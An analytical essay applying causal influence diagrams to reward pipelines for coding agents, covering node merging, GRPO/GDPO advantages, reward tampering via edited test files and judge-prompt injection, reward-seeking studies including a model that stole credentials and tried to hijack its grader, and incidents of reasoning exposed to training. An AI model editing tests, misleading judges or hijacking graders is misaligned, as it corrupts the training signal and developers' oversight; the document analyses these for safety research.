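If a pipeline computes a number $r$ for each rollout, there is a simple argument for drawing its reward function as one node: a composition of functions is itself a function. However many scorers the training system runs in the coding example, the whole sequence takes in a rollout and gives out one number. (If the judge samples its answers, the random seed has to count as part of the input.) Everything the developers could have set differently can go into the reward parameter, which becomes a list:

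$$\Theta = (\Theta_F,\ \Theta_T,\ \Theta_J,\ \Theta_M,\ \Theta_{\text{agg}})$$

$\Theta_F$ is the pattern the format rule matches, and $\Theta_T$ is the set of test files. $\Theta_J$ contains the judge's weights, prompt and rubric, $\Theta_M$ contains the reward model's weights, and $\Theta_{\text{agg}}$ contains the coefficients, the gate and the length limits. If we group all of these into $\Theta$, the reward is $r = R(S; \Theta)$, as in the tampering paper. Everitt and colleagues do this on a small scale in their gridworld, which has separate tiles for the rock and diamond parameters but one node for both in the diagram.

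The resulting diagram may still give wrong answers about incentives and interventions, depending partly on what the merged node contains. If it holds the values of all the nodes it replaces, as $\Theta$ does, we keep those values but can no longer see which arrows belonged to which part. If it holds a single number computed from them, as $r$ does for the scores, we lose the separate values too.

### False paths

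*Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for merging nodes into clusters. The merged diagram has an arrow from one cluster to another whenever a node in the first has an arrow to a node in the second.

This rule preserves every path from the agent to the reward. Replacing each node on a path in the detailed diagram with the cluster that contains it gives a path in the merged diagram, which may be shorter because steps inside a cluster disappear. So if the merged diagram has no path from the agent's decision through $\Theta$ to the reward, the detailed diagram has no such path through any part of $\Theta$, and no part of $\Theta$ carries a control incentive.

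The reverse doesn't hold, because the merged diagram can have a path that the detailed one lacks. Suppose the developers of the coding agent also run a linter, a program that warns about bad style, and log the number of warnings but leave it out of $r$. The linter's configuration file, $\Theta_L$, is in the agent's sandbox but outside the repository, so the agent can edit it without changing anything the other scorers read. The agent can't change any other setting. The detailed diagram therefore has no path from the agent through any setting to the reward. If we add $\Theta_L$ to the list in $\Theta$, the agent can affect $\Theta$ by editing the linter's configuration, and $\Theta$ affects $r$ through the rubric and the tests. The merged diagram then has a path from the agent through the reward function to the reward, even though the agent can't change its reward by editing any setting.

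A false path like this appears when one arrow enters the merged node at one member, another arrow leaves from a different member, and no path connects the two members. Anand and colleagues find the same asymmetry for statistical dependence. If two clusters are separated in the merged graph, they are separated in every detailed graph that fits it, but clusters that appear connected in the merged graph may be separated in some of those detailed graphs.

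The error is at least on the cautious side. A merged diagram can rule out an incentive, but a path in it is only a reason to look closer, because the path may not exist in the detailed diagram, and even a real path only "admits" an incentive. The error matters more when developers want to check a repair. Suppose the agent can edit both the test files and the linter's configuration, and the developers then move the tests to a server it can't reach. The repair removes the path through $\Theta_T$ from the detailed diagram. The merged diagram doesn't change, because the agent can still edit the linter's configuration, and that keeps the arrow from the agent to $\Theta$.

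The easy fix in this example is to prune before merging. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) proves that deleting a variable that affects nothing else in the model doesn't change any causal conclusion about the remaining variables. The warnings affect nothing in the diagram, so they can be deleted. The linter's configuration then affects nothing either, so it can be deleted too. Every setting left in $\Theta$ now has some path to $r$, so if the agent can influence one of them, the path in the merged diagram is real.

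### Loops

Merging can also produce a loop, which a causal influence diagram can't contain. This happens most easily with scores. Imagine a version of the coding task in which the agent writes a first fix, the training system runs the tests and shows it the result, and the agent revises its work before the judge reads it. Suppose too that the first test result is the one that counts as $T$. The detailed diagram contains the path

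$$T \to \text{revision} \to J$$

which is harmless. If we merge $T$ and $J$ into one node called "scores", there is an arrow from the scores to the revision and another from the revision back to the scores. Neither can be computed first.

The original coding example doesn't have this problem, because the training system scores the rollout only after it has ended. Any tests the agent runs itself are part of the rollout. Merging scores is therefore safe if the agent sees none of them before its last action.

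Anand and colleagues call a grouping *inadmissible* if it creates a loop, which even a sensible grouping can easily do. Their example is the effect of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, on the risk of stroke. In their diagram, the drug affects sleep quality, blood pressure affects a patient's other illnesses, and medication history affects whether the patient gets the drug. These three arrows do not form a loop. But if an analyst puts sleep quality and blood pressure in one cluster, and age, other illnesses and medication history in another, then the drug affects the first cluster, the first affects the second, and the second affects the drug. Leaving medication history as its own node removes the loop.

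*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) makes such groupings usable by allowing loops between clusters as long as the underlying detailed graph has none. A merged graph has at least one compatible detailed graph unless one of its loops consists entirely of single-member clusters. In the coding example, the score cluster has two members and the revision cluster has one, so the loop can only mean that one score comes before the revision and the other after it. The merged graph doesn't show which score comes first. The paper gives rules for deriving every claim about interventions on clusters that holds in all compatible detailed graphs. But these rules concern the effects of interventions, and the theorem on control incentives still needs a diagram without loops. For incentives, it is simpler to keep scores from different times in separate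 nodes, as Everitt and colleagues do with $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$.

Merging settings is usually safer, since developers normally choose them before the rollout starts. Tampering with a setting doesn't by itself create a loop, because the path runs from the agent's action to $\Theta$ to $r$ and stops there. Merging creates a loop only if one setting influences a decision by the agent and that decision influences another setting. For example, an agent might open a file containing the judge's rubric and rewrite the tests in response. The detailed diagram then has the path $\Theta_J \to A \to \Theta_T$, which becomes a loop if $\Theta_J$ and $\Theta_T$ are one node.

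The same problem can arise when one node represents a setting at different times. Everitt and colleagues analyze agents that always pursue the current reward function but take into account that it may change. For such an agent, $\Theta_2$ influences the second action, $A_2$, because it determines what the agent is trying to achieve at that point. $A_2$ can then influence $\Theta_3$. A single node for the reward function throughout the episode would therefore have an arrow to $A_2$ and an arrow back from it.

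### Total cholesterol

So far the merged node has kept a full list of values. If it keeps only a total, an instruction to set that total is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify how to set the parts.

The standard example comes from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004). Researchers find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. They don't know that there are two kinds, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change the two in different proportions, so trials of low-cholesterol diets get different results. Spirtes and Scheines present the case as hypothetical, but according to Rubenstein and colleagues, some real experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it decreased it.

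Spirtes and Scheines give two versions of the example, with these risks of heart disease:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk, first version | Risk, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, setting total cholesterol to medium gives a risk of 0.1 if we do it with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 if we do it with low HDL and high LDL. In their population, where 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, the overall risk is about 0.48, so the same intervention on the total can either lower the risk or raise it. Observational data don't settle the matter, because the risk among people who already have medium cholesterol is about 0.61, which neither intervention produces. A randomized trial would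 give a definite number, but it would depend on the diets used in the trial, and nothing in the results would show this. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to give the whole range, or to say that one can't tell.

In the second version, the two rows with medium cholesterol have the same risk of heart disease, because heart disease now depends on the two kinds of cholesterol only through their total. Setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.3 however it is done. But the example also includes another illness, Disease 1, which depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high. Whether an intervention on a total is ambiguous therefore depends on which effect we are asking about. Setting total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease but an ambiguous effect on Disease 1.

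Rubenstein and colleagues generalize this into a test of whether a coarse causal model is consistent with a detailed one. The test uses two maps. The map $\tau$ takes each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, for example by adding HDL and LDL. The map $\omega$ takes each allowed intervention on the detailed model to an intervention on the coarse model, or to no intervention. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if three conditions hold.

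First, for every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\left(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\right) = P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

where $X$ stands for the detailed variables and $Y$ for the coarse ones. We can intervene in the detailed model and then add up the results, or intervene directly in the coarse model, and the probabilities must be the same. The first version of the cholesterol example fails here. Both ways of reaching a medium total correspond to the same coarse intervention, which can't give a risk of 0.1 and of 0.8.

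Second, every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that it can be carried out.

The third condition is that $\omega$ preserves order. If one detailed intervention does everything that another does and something more, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Rubenstein and colleagues give an example in which only this condition fails. Let $X_1$ always be 1, let $X_2$ vary at random, and let the coarse variable $Y_1$ be their sum. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes $Y_1$ equal to 1. If we then set $X_1$ to 0 as well, $Y_1$ becomes 0. The second step adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model we have to undo setting $Y_1$ to 1 before we can set it to 0. The probabilities match at every step, but the detailed interventions can be combined and their coarse counterparts cannot.

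All three conditions depend on which interventions are allowed. If every diet in use raised LDL and left HDL unchanged, total cholesterol would be a good variable. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, therefore ask modellers to state how each high-level intervention is carried out in detail, if necessary as a probability distribution over several methods. This makes it possible to measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from the detailed model's, instead of only checking whether they match exactly.

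### Setting the reward

The reward in the coding example looks a lot like total cholesterol. Consider two rollouts with correct format and no length penalty:

$$T=1,\ J=M=0: \quad r = 0.5 \qquad\qquad T=0,\ J=M=1: \quad r = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$$

Suppose two responses both get a reward of 0.5. The first passes the tests but has a useless final message, and the second is broken code with a message that both the judge and the reward model score highly. "Set the reward to 0.5" may therefore be as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to medium".

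The reward $r$ differs from total cholesterol if the training algorithm uses only $r$. Total cholesterol is a sum that researchers define. The body responds to HDL and LDL separately, and the sum can't change unless one of them does. The reward is a number that the training system calculates, stores in memory and passes on, so a programmer can overwrite it with 0.5 and leave $T$, $J$ and $M$ as they were. Under GRPO, with the other rollouts held fixed, a reward of 0.5 has the same effect on the model update whichever scores lie behind it. This is the second version of the cholesterol example, with the model update in place of heart disease.

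"Setting the reward" has to mean overwriting $r$ for a given rollout. If we instead got a reward of 0.5 by swapping one of these rollouts for the other, training would reinforce different text, so the updates would differ even though the rewards were the same.

In this case we can also leave the scores out of the diagram. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in a model without loops, deleting variables that nobody intervenes on gives an exact transformation. We can therefore draw $r$ as depending directly on the rollout and $\Theta$, provided we never ask what would happen if only the judge's score were different. This is probably the best justification for the single node, but it no longer holds once somebody wants to change one score and not the others.

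The ambiguity returns when the scores have effects that bypass $r$. Some of these may be minor. If the developers have a chart of how many rollouts pass the tests, setting $r$ to 0.5 has no definite effect on the chart unless we know whether $T$ changed. This is the counterpart of Disease 1. GDPO is the important case, because its advantages bypass $r$ altogether. Take a group in which the other three rollouts all pass the tests and get 0.1 from both the judge and the reward model, for a total of 0.55 each. These are the advantages of the fourth rollout:

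| Scores of the fourth rollout | $r$ | GRPO | GDPO, before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T=1,\ J=0,\ M=0$ | 0.5 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| $T=0,\ J=1,\ M=1$ | 0.5 | −1.50 | 0 |

In the first row, all four rollouts pass the tests, so $T$ contributes nothing to the GDPO advantage, and the rollout comes last on the other two scores. In the second row, it comes last on the tests and first on the other two scores, and the contributions cancel because the weight of 0.5 on the tests equals the combined weights of 0.3 and 0.2 on the others. GRPO makes the rollout less likely to the same extent in both cases, while GDPO makes it less likely in the first case and has no effect in the second. "Set the reward to 0.5" is therefore ambiguous here, just as "set total cholesterol to medium" is.

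Economists have the same difficulty with totals such as years of education or calories. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, study a total $A = \sum_j \alpha_j A_j$ whose parts affect an outcome with coefficients $\beta_j$. If an intervention that raises the total by one unit raises part $j$ by an average of $d_j$, then the effect on the outcome is

$$\sum_j \beta_j d_j, \qquad \text{where } \sum_j \alpha_j d_j = 1$$

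So the effect of the total generally depends on the $d_j$, which describe how one carries out the intervention. Tsao and colleagues argue that any causal claim about a total assumes some way of carrying it out, usually without stating it. The effect does not depend on the $d_j$ if every $\beta_j$ is the same multiple of $\alpha_j$, since the sum then always equals that multiple.

We can apply this to GDPO if we treat the standard deviations as fixed. Its effective weights, $w_k/\sigma_k$, are proportional to the weights in $r$ only if every score has the same standard deviation. If the judge's scores have a tenth the standard deviation of the test results, a given increase in $r$ raises the advantage ten times as much when it comes from the judge. GRPO always meets the condition because it uses a single denominator for all the scores.

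### Changing the reward function

"Changing the reward function" is ambiguous under both algorithms. Setting $\Theta$ to a complete list of values is a definite intervention, but the phrase doesn't specify a list. Here are two ways of changing the coding agent's reward function:

- Replace the test suite with one that always passes.
- Change the weights on tests, judge and reward model from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

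The broken code with the good message had a reward of 0.5, and either change raises it to 1. The working code with the useless message also had a reward of 0.5, which stays the same after the first change but drops to 0 after the second. Anyone who looked only at the first rollout would find the two changes equivalent.

The phrase "the reward function" therefore works better in some claims than in others. "The agent has no incentive to change the reward function" makes sense because it means the agent has no incentive to change any part of it. But "If the agent changed the reward function, training would make it worse at coding" is neither true nor false until we specify the change.

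One must also decide which actions count as making the change. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well and tells him to try again. She accepts his action as the right intervention only when the result agrees with her prediction. The paper proves that if one interprets interventions in this circular way, every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every experimental test. It also proves that four reasonable-looking requirements on interpretations together lead to this circularity.

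A similar dispute could arise about reward tampering. Suppose a developer claims that an agent never changes its reward function, and the agent then replaces a library that the tests import so that every test passes. The developer could reply that the agent changed only the code it was supposed to work on, not the reward function. Unless the developer said in advance which code counts as part of the tests, no experiment could refute the claim.

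### Whether trained models aim at the grader

One could object that this argument is about what the pipeline rewards, and that a trained model may not aim at the reward. Control incentives concern optimal policies, and training might produce one that is far from optimal and much less systematic. A coding model might learn to mark difficult tests as skipped because doing so earned reward before, without representing the process that rewards it.

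*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, uses this example to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. It defines a model as reward-seeking if the model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers wanted to measure this without relying on models' written reasoning, since a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. They also didn't want to describe the grader in the prompt, because models can be suspicious of such claims.

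Their method is to change the model's beliefs by further training on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if some fact were true. In one case, the documents imply that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in Python) over for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions, or the documents may just have brought comprehensions to mind. To separate these explanations, the documents also describe a second authority with the opposite preference: the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. A second copy of the model gets documents with the two preferences exchanged. The measure is

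$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. Both copies have read about comprehensions and loops, so mere familiarity should cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When they set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed small. They also tested honesty with a task in which the model has to promise not to use a restricted tool, then can't finish the work without it. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late checkpoint kept its promise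 than on whether the early one did. To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward-hack. Its grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is fairly good evidence that some models do come to aim at something like the reward, at least before safety training. It is weaker evidence that they aim at one thing. The documents present the grader as a single party with a single preference, and they never set a test suite against a judge. Højmark and colleagues also use "grader" for a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation and a monitor in deployment, although a monitor may have no influence on any reward. What the experiment changes is the model's belief, while the real pipeline stays as it was. In the terms of the diagram, it tests for an arrow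 from information about $\Theta$ to the agent's decision. (If a model's beliefs about its grader are accurate, this is the kind of arrow that can lead to a loop when the agent can also change $\Theta$.)

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. They regard the result, Hacker-Opus, as a plausible stand-in for what ordinary training might produce if nobody worked to prevent reward hacking. Hacker-Opus cheated during training and went further in later simulated tests. In one simulation, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster, tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and tried to hijack the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or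 get a high score. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out unauthorized attacks.

An agent that uses a stolen answer key leaves the grader working as designed and gives it the right answers, whereas an agent that hijacks the grader changes how the score is produced. Hacker-Opus tried both in the same simulation. This is consistent with the final score being its goal and the parts of the pipeline being alternative ways to reach it. For such a model, a single node for $r$ reasonably summarizes what it pursues. A single node for $\Theta$ is less useful, because developers who want to protect the pipeline need to know which parts the agent can reach.

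Hacker-Opus also behaved well in evaluations where there was no clear grader or where no misbehavior would earn a high reward, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current episode. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but Anthropic could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. So a diagram of its behavior needs a variable for whether the model recognizes a grader. The diagrams of reward tampering don't include one.

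In November 2026, Redwood Research reported that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to reward-hack because doing so raises their score. But TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports much lower rates of cheating for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On a 25-scenario benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. A low rate of cheating doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker may behave well when it expects good behavior to earn the reward.

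There are hints that models treat different kinds of graders differently. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* quotes a model's reasoning about whether a warning of manual review was a bluff, so it was apparently considering human reviewers as well as the automatic score. Astral Codex Ten also describes a suggestion by OpenAI cofounder John Schulman that the important difference is between automated graders and those that apply a rubric. A model can hack an automated grader but can only flatter or otherwise game one that applies a rubric, and Schulman thinks models treat people more like rubric graders.

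If Schulman is right, a model trained on the coding example might learn one strategy for the tests and another for the judge, in which case "the grader" would refer to two targets. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this. One copy of a model would read documents in which test suites reward comprehensions and judges reward loops, and another copy would read the reverse. A large gap in either direction would mean the model distinguishes between the two scorers and gives one priority.

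## Which parts are inputs and which are the function

In the formula $r = R(S; \Theta)$, $S$ is the input to the reward function, and $\Theta$ is the settings that determine which function it is. To protect the reward function, or to say that an agent tampered with it, developers have to know which parts of the pipeline belong to $S$ and which belong to $\Theta$.

Mathematics alone doesn't tell them. As with the gridworld's parameter tiles, we can read any formula $f(x, \theta)$ as a function of $x$ with the setting $\theta$, or as one fixed function of the pair, and get the same number. For the coding agent's tests, at least three divisions are possible:

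| The function | Its input |
|---|---|
| Python interpreter | test runner, test files, agent's code |
| interpreter and test runner | test files, agent's code |
| interpreter, test runner and test files | agent's code |

The test result $T$ is the same in every row. An agent that rewrites the test files changes the function under the last division but only the input under the other two. Under the first division, all test suites written in Python share one reward function, which is true in a sense but not very useful.

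### A remedy that depends on the division

One remedy that Everitt and colleagues propose against reward function tampering is to have the agent judge future states by its current reward function. This works only if the pipeline is divided correctly into inputs and function. At time $k$, the agent adds up the rewards $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ for future times $t$. Suppose such an agent can't fix the bug and considers replacing the test files with ones that always pass. The format is correct, there is no length penalty, and the judge and the reward model would each give 0.5 with or without the replacement.

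If the test files belong to $\Theta$, the agent scores its plan with the original tests. The code fails them, and the predicted reward is $0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25$, the same as if the agent had not changed the test files. If the test files belong to $S$, the agent scores the edited repository with the tests now in it, and the predicted reward is 0.75. Two teams could therefore implement the same remedy, and only the team that put the test files in $\Theta$ would get an agent with no reason to change them.

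The remedy also assumes that the reward function is *private*, meaning it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. Test files in a repository don't fit this assumption well. The agent sees their output whenever it runs them, and other software may run them too, so the agent could have reasons to edit them unrelated to its score.

GRPO and GDPO involve no such planning. They reinforce whatever scored well, and the edited tests earn 0.75 regardless of which parts count as inputs and which as the function. For a language model trained this way, the division affects what developers conclude from a causal diagram and which parts they decide to lock.

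### Four criteria

Who sets a part of the pipeline doesn't always determine whether it is an input or belongs to the function. By that criterion, the test files, the rubric and the judge's instructions would belong to the function because developers choose them, while the code and the final message would be inputs because the agent writes them. But developers also choose the task, and the bug report is surely an input. The test log is also hard to classify this way because it comes from running the agent's code against the developers' tests.

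One could instead separate the function from its inputs by how long each part stays the same, since a function stays fixed while its inputs change. The judge's weights and instructions can stay the same for a whole training run. The test files and the rubric stay the same for every rollout on one task but change with the next task. The tests are therefore an input if the function has to stay fixed for the whole run, but part of the function if it only has to stay fixed for a group of rollouts on the same prompt. The shorter period fits GRPO better, since GRPO compares rollouts only within a group.

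Whether the agent's output can reach a part is a poor test of whether that part is an input. Under this test, a part would stop belonging to the function as soon as the agent could change it, so reward function tampering would be impossible by definition. Knowing which parts the agent can reach is still very useful for deciding what to protect after the inputs and the function have been separated.

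The last criterion comes from Everitt and colleagues, who distinguish a function from the link between the world and the function's input. The function takes a concrete string of bits and can be queried at will. The link is harder to query, and they describe it, "somewhat loosely", by how changing a relevant fact would affect what the function receives. In the coding example, developers can save the judge's prompt and run the judge on it repeatedly, or change one word and run it again, but to find out how the test log would look if the bug were really fixed, somebody has to fix the bug.

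This contrast separates the pipeline from the world outside it. It is less helpful inside the pipeline, where developers can swap the test files in a query as easily as they can swap the code. Also, not every scorer is fully queryable, since a reward for speed, like the one Hu and colleagues use, can differ between two runs of the same program.

To apply the criteria, suppose that the coding judge also receives a reference answer, namely the fix that a human developer made for the same bug:

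| Part | Who sets it | Stays the same for | Can the agent's output change it? | By the query contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | developers | one task | yes, if the sandbox allows it | either |
| Reference answer | developers | one task | only if it is in the sandbox | either |
| Rubric text | developers | one task | only if it is in the sandbox | either |
| Judge instructions | developers | the whole run | only if they are in the sandbox | either |
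| Judge weights | whoever trained the judge | the whole run | no | function |
| Test log | the test runner | one rollout | yes | input to the judge |
| Final message | agent | one rollout | yes | input |
| Reasoning | agent | one rollout | yes | input, if a scorer receives it |

The judge's weights are part of the function by every criterion, and the final message is an input. The four parts in between, which people are likely to argue about, could be either under the query contrast.

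### Test files in a repository the agent can edit

The criteria conflict most over test files. In a 2025 post on monitoring models' reasoning, OpenAI described training environments in which an agent could view and edit files in a partly implemented repository and had to make all the unit tests pass. During training, the agent found two reward hacks that affected nearly all the environments. A monitor that could read the agent's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

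Suppose the coding agent replaces a check in a test file with a print statement. The training system then runs the agent's version of the file instead of the developers' version, even though the file was supposed to stay the same for every rollout on the task. If the next rollout starts from a fresh copy, the edit affects only this rollout.

The developers' stored copy hasn't changed, but $T$ comes from the copy in the sandbox. The implemented reward function is whatever the training system actually computes, so it did change for this one rollout. Everitt and colleagues' definition doesn't require the change to last beyond the episode. An edit to something that later rollouts share, such as a cached testing library, would be worse, because the altered function would also score rollouts in which the model had done nothing wrong.

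Even the temporary change matters under GRPO. Suppose all four rollouts in a group contain broken code worth 0.25, but one edits its tests and gets 0.75. Its advantage is $+1.5$, and each of the others gets $-0.5$. The comparison makes sense only if all four rewards use the same standard, but one came from a different test suite.

The same edit also tampers with the judge's input. The judge's weights, instructions and rubric are unchanged, but the log it reads now shows a pass for code that doesn't work. So a single edit can tamper with the function of one scorer and the input of another.

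Some edits to test files are a legitimate part of the task. An agent that fixes a bug may reasonably add a test for it, and if the task were to write tests for an existing module, the test files would be the response. Developers can't tell from a file's name whether it is part of the response or part of the reward function, so they have to decide before the rollout which versions of which files they will use to score it.

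A workable rule is that a part belongs to the function if the developers fix it in advance and intend it to be the same for all the rollouts they compare. By this rule, $\Theta$ contains the test files, the reference answer, the rubric, the aggregator, and the judge's instructions and weights. The code change and the final message are inputs. The test log is an input to the judge and an intermediate result of the pipeline. The developers can then use reach to identify which parts of $\Theta$ need protection, for example by restoring the original test files before scoring. But the rule depends on the developers' intent, so an outsider can't always apply it by reading the code.

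### The judge's prompt as program and data

A prompted judge makes the rule harder to enforce because inputs and parts of the function appear in the same prompt. The coding judge's prompt might start with instructions, continue with the rubric and the reference fix, and end with the code change, the test log and the agent's final message. The training system joins all this into one sequence of tokens, the judge model writes a reply, and the training system extracts a number from the reply.

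A prompted judge's weights define the function its network computes, and the whole sequence is the input. The pipeline's developers treat the rubric as part of the program and the response being graded as data, but the network receives both in the same sequence. Headings can show where the response begins, but a response can contain headings too. Model developers also train their models to give some parts of a conversation more authority than others, but this learned tendency can fail. Programmers solved a similar problem, database commands hidden in user input, by sending the command and the values separately so that the database never executes a value, but a prompted judge has no strict equivalent.

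The coding agent could claim in its final message that all the tests pass when they don't. If the judge believes it, the agent has corrupted the judge's information about the software, which is input tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less reason to do this when it shares its observations with the reward function, because it needs accurate information for its own work. This doesn't deter the coding agent, which can mislead the judge while keeping an accurate view of the repository.

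The message might also be true but unusually polished. If the judge gives extra points for polish, this is ordinary gaming, because the agent has changed neither the function nor the accuracy of the information the judge receives.

The hard case is when the judge receives a message that the reviewers have waived the error-handling criterion. If the judge accepts this, it grades without that criterion. The weights and the stored rubric are unchanged, so in one sense only the input changed. But the score is the same as if the agent had deleted the criterion from the rubric file, which would have been reward function tampering. The two descriptions draw the line between input and function in different places, and the network's architecture gives no reason to prefer the developers' line.

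Developers can query the judge as often as they like, so they can at least test whether a sentence works as evidence or as an instruction. They can insert the sentence into prompts that contain many other responses, both good and bad. If it lowers the influence of the error-handling criterion for all of them, it works like an edit to the rubric.

Text can change a score without looking like an instruction. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is the exploitation of writing style, especially length. Reward models learn to favor such patterns from their preference data, and the models trained on their scores write longer and longer responses. Reasoning models have a variant that the survey calls stalling tokens, which look like deep thought but mainly keep the score high. Length exploitation also occurs with DPO,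 which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, so the problem isn't limited to reward models.

Habits of this kind can build up during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a growing list of penalties for patterns that recur across many responses, even in different contexts. When a model was trained on clinical counselling with a reward model but no penalties, the average number of these patterns per reply almost tripled.

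This evidence mostly concerns reward models, where the line between input and function is relatively clear. Developers don't write instructions for a reward model in each prompt, so the response is plainly input, and the fault is that the function rewards features nobody wanted it to. A prompted judge may well have the same weaknesses, since its developers usually train it on human preferences too. It also follows instructions, and the text it grades can contain some.

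### Reasoning that reached the grader

Between the rollout and the judge's prompt there is another piece of code, a template that selects which fields to include. It is easy to overlook because it doesn't compute a score. Write a rollout as $y = (c, a, m)$, where $c$ is the reasoning, $a$ is the actions and their results, and $m$ is the final message. Suppose the developers mean the template to leave out the reasoning, but a mistake lets it through:

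$$s(y) = (a, m) \qquad\qquad s'(y) = (c, a, m)$$

The judge $J$ is the same function in both cases, and only its input differs. But the whole pipeline takes $y$ as input, and its reward as a function of $y$ may have changed. Two rollouts with the same actions and message get the same score from $J(s(y))$, apart from the judge's randomness, but can get different scores from $J(s'(y))$ because of what the model wrote while thinking. By the rule above, the template is part of the function, since developers fix it in advance for all the rollouts they compare. A mistake in the template therefore changes the function, but it isn't tampering, because the agent had no part in it.

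Developers have a good reason to leave a model's reasoning out of the reward's inputs. They read the reasoning, or have other models read it, to find out what the model is trying to do. If the reward depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, which makes it less useful as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed reasoning to training pressure.

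#### Anthropic

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). In the largest, a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in a comment on the article, the error occurred in three areas: computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of STEM environments. So the reward for Mythos Preview may have depended on reasoning in those environments but not elsewhere.

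An earlier error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning to the oversight signal in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning also reached the oversight signal, but apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether preventing this was a priority. That case is harder to call a wiring error because there was no settled plan to depart from.

Redwood Research speculates that many groups built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. One check it suggests is to read the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples have the error, the chance that at least one of the 100 has it is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or about 99.98%. If 0.01% have it, the chance is about 1%, so this check would probably have missed the earlier error.

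Another check is to take random rollouts, change only the reasoning, and see whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. This intervenes on $c$ while holding $a$ and $m$ fixed, and it can run automatically at scale. It tests the whole reward function, including parts that nobody thinks of as graders. If the coding agent's length penalty counts reasoning tokens, for instance, the replacement text needs to be the same length, or the reward will change for that reason alone.

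A positive result shows that the reward depends on the reasoning, but that isn't necessarily an error. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives part of its format score for reasoning blocks, and Bin Tarek and Beheshti deliberately penalize reasoning sections that merely state the answer. Developers still have to say whether they intended the dependence.

#### OpenAI

The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of the training signal. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. An automated system it had built to detect this kind of exposure found several cases in past training runs.

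Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the affected reward parts as graders, language models that read transcripts and produce scores used in the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. Other affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant.

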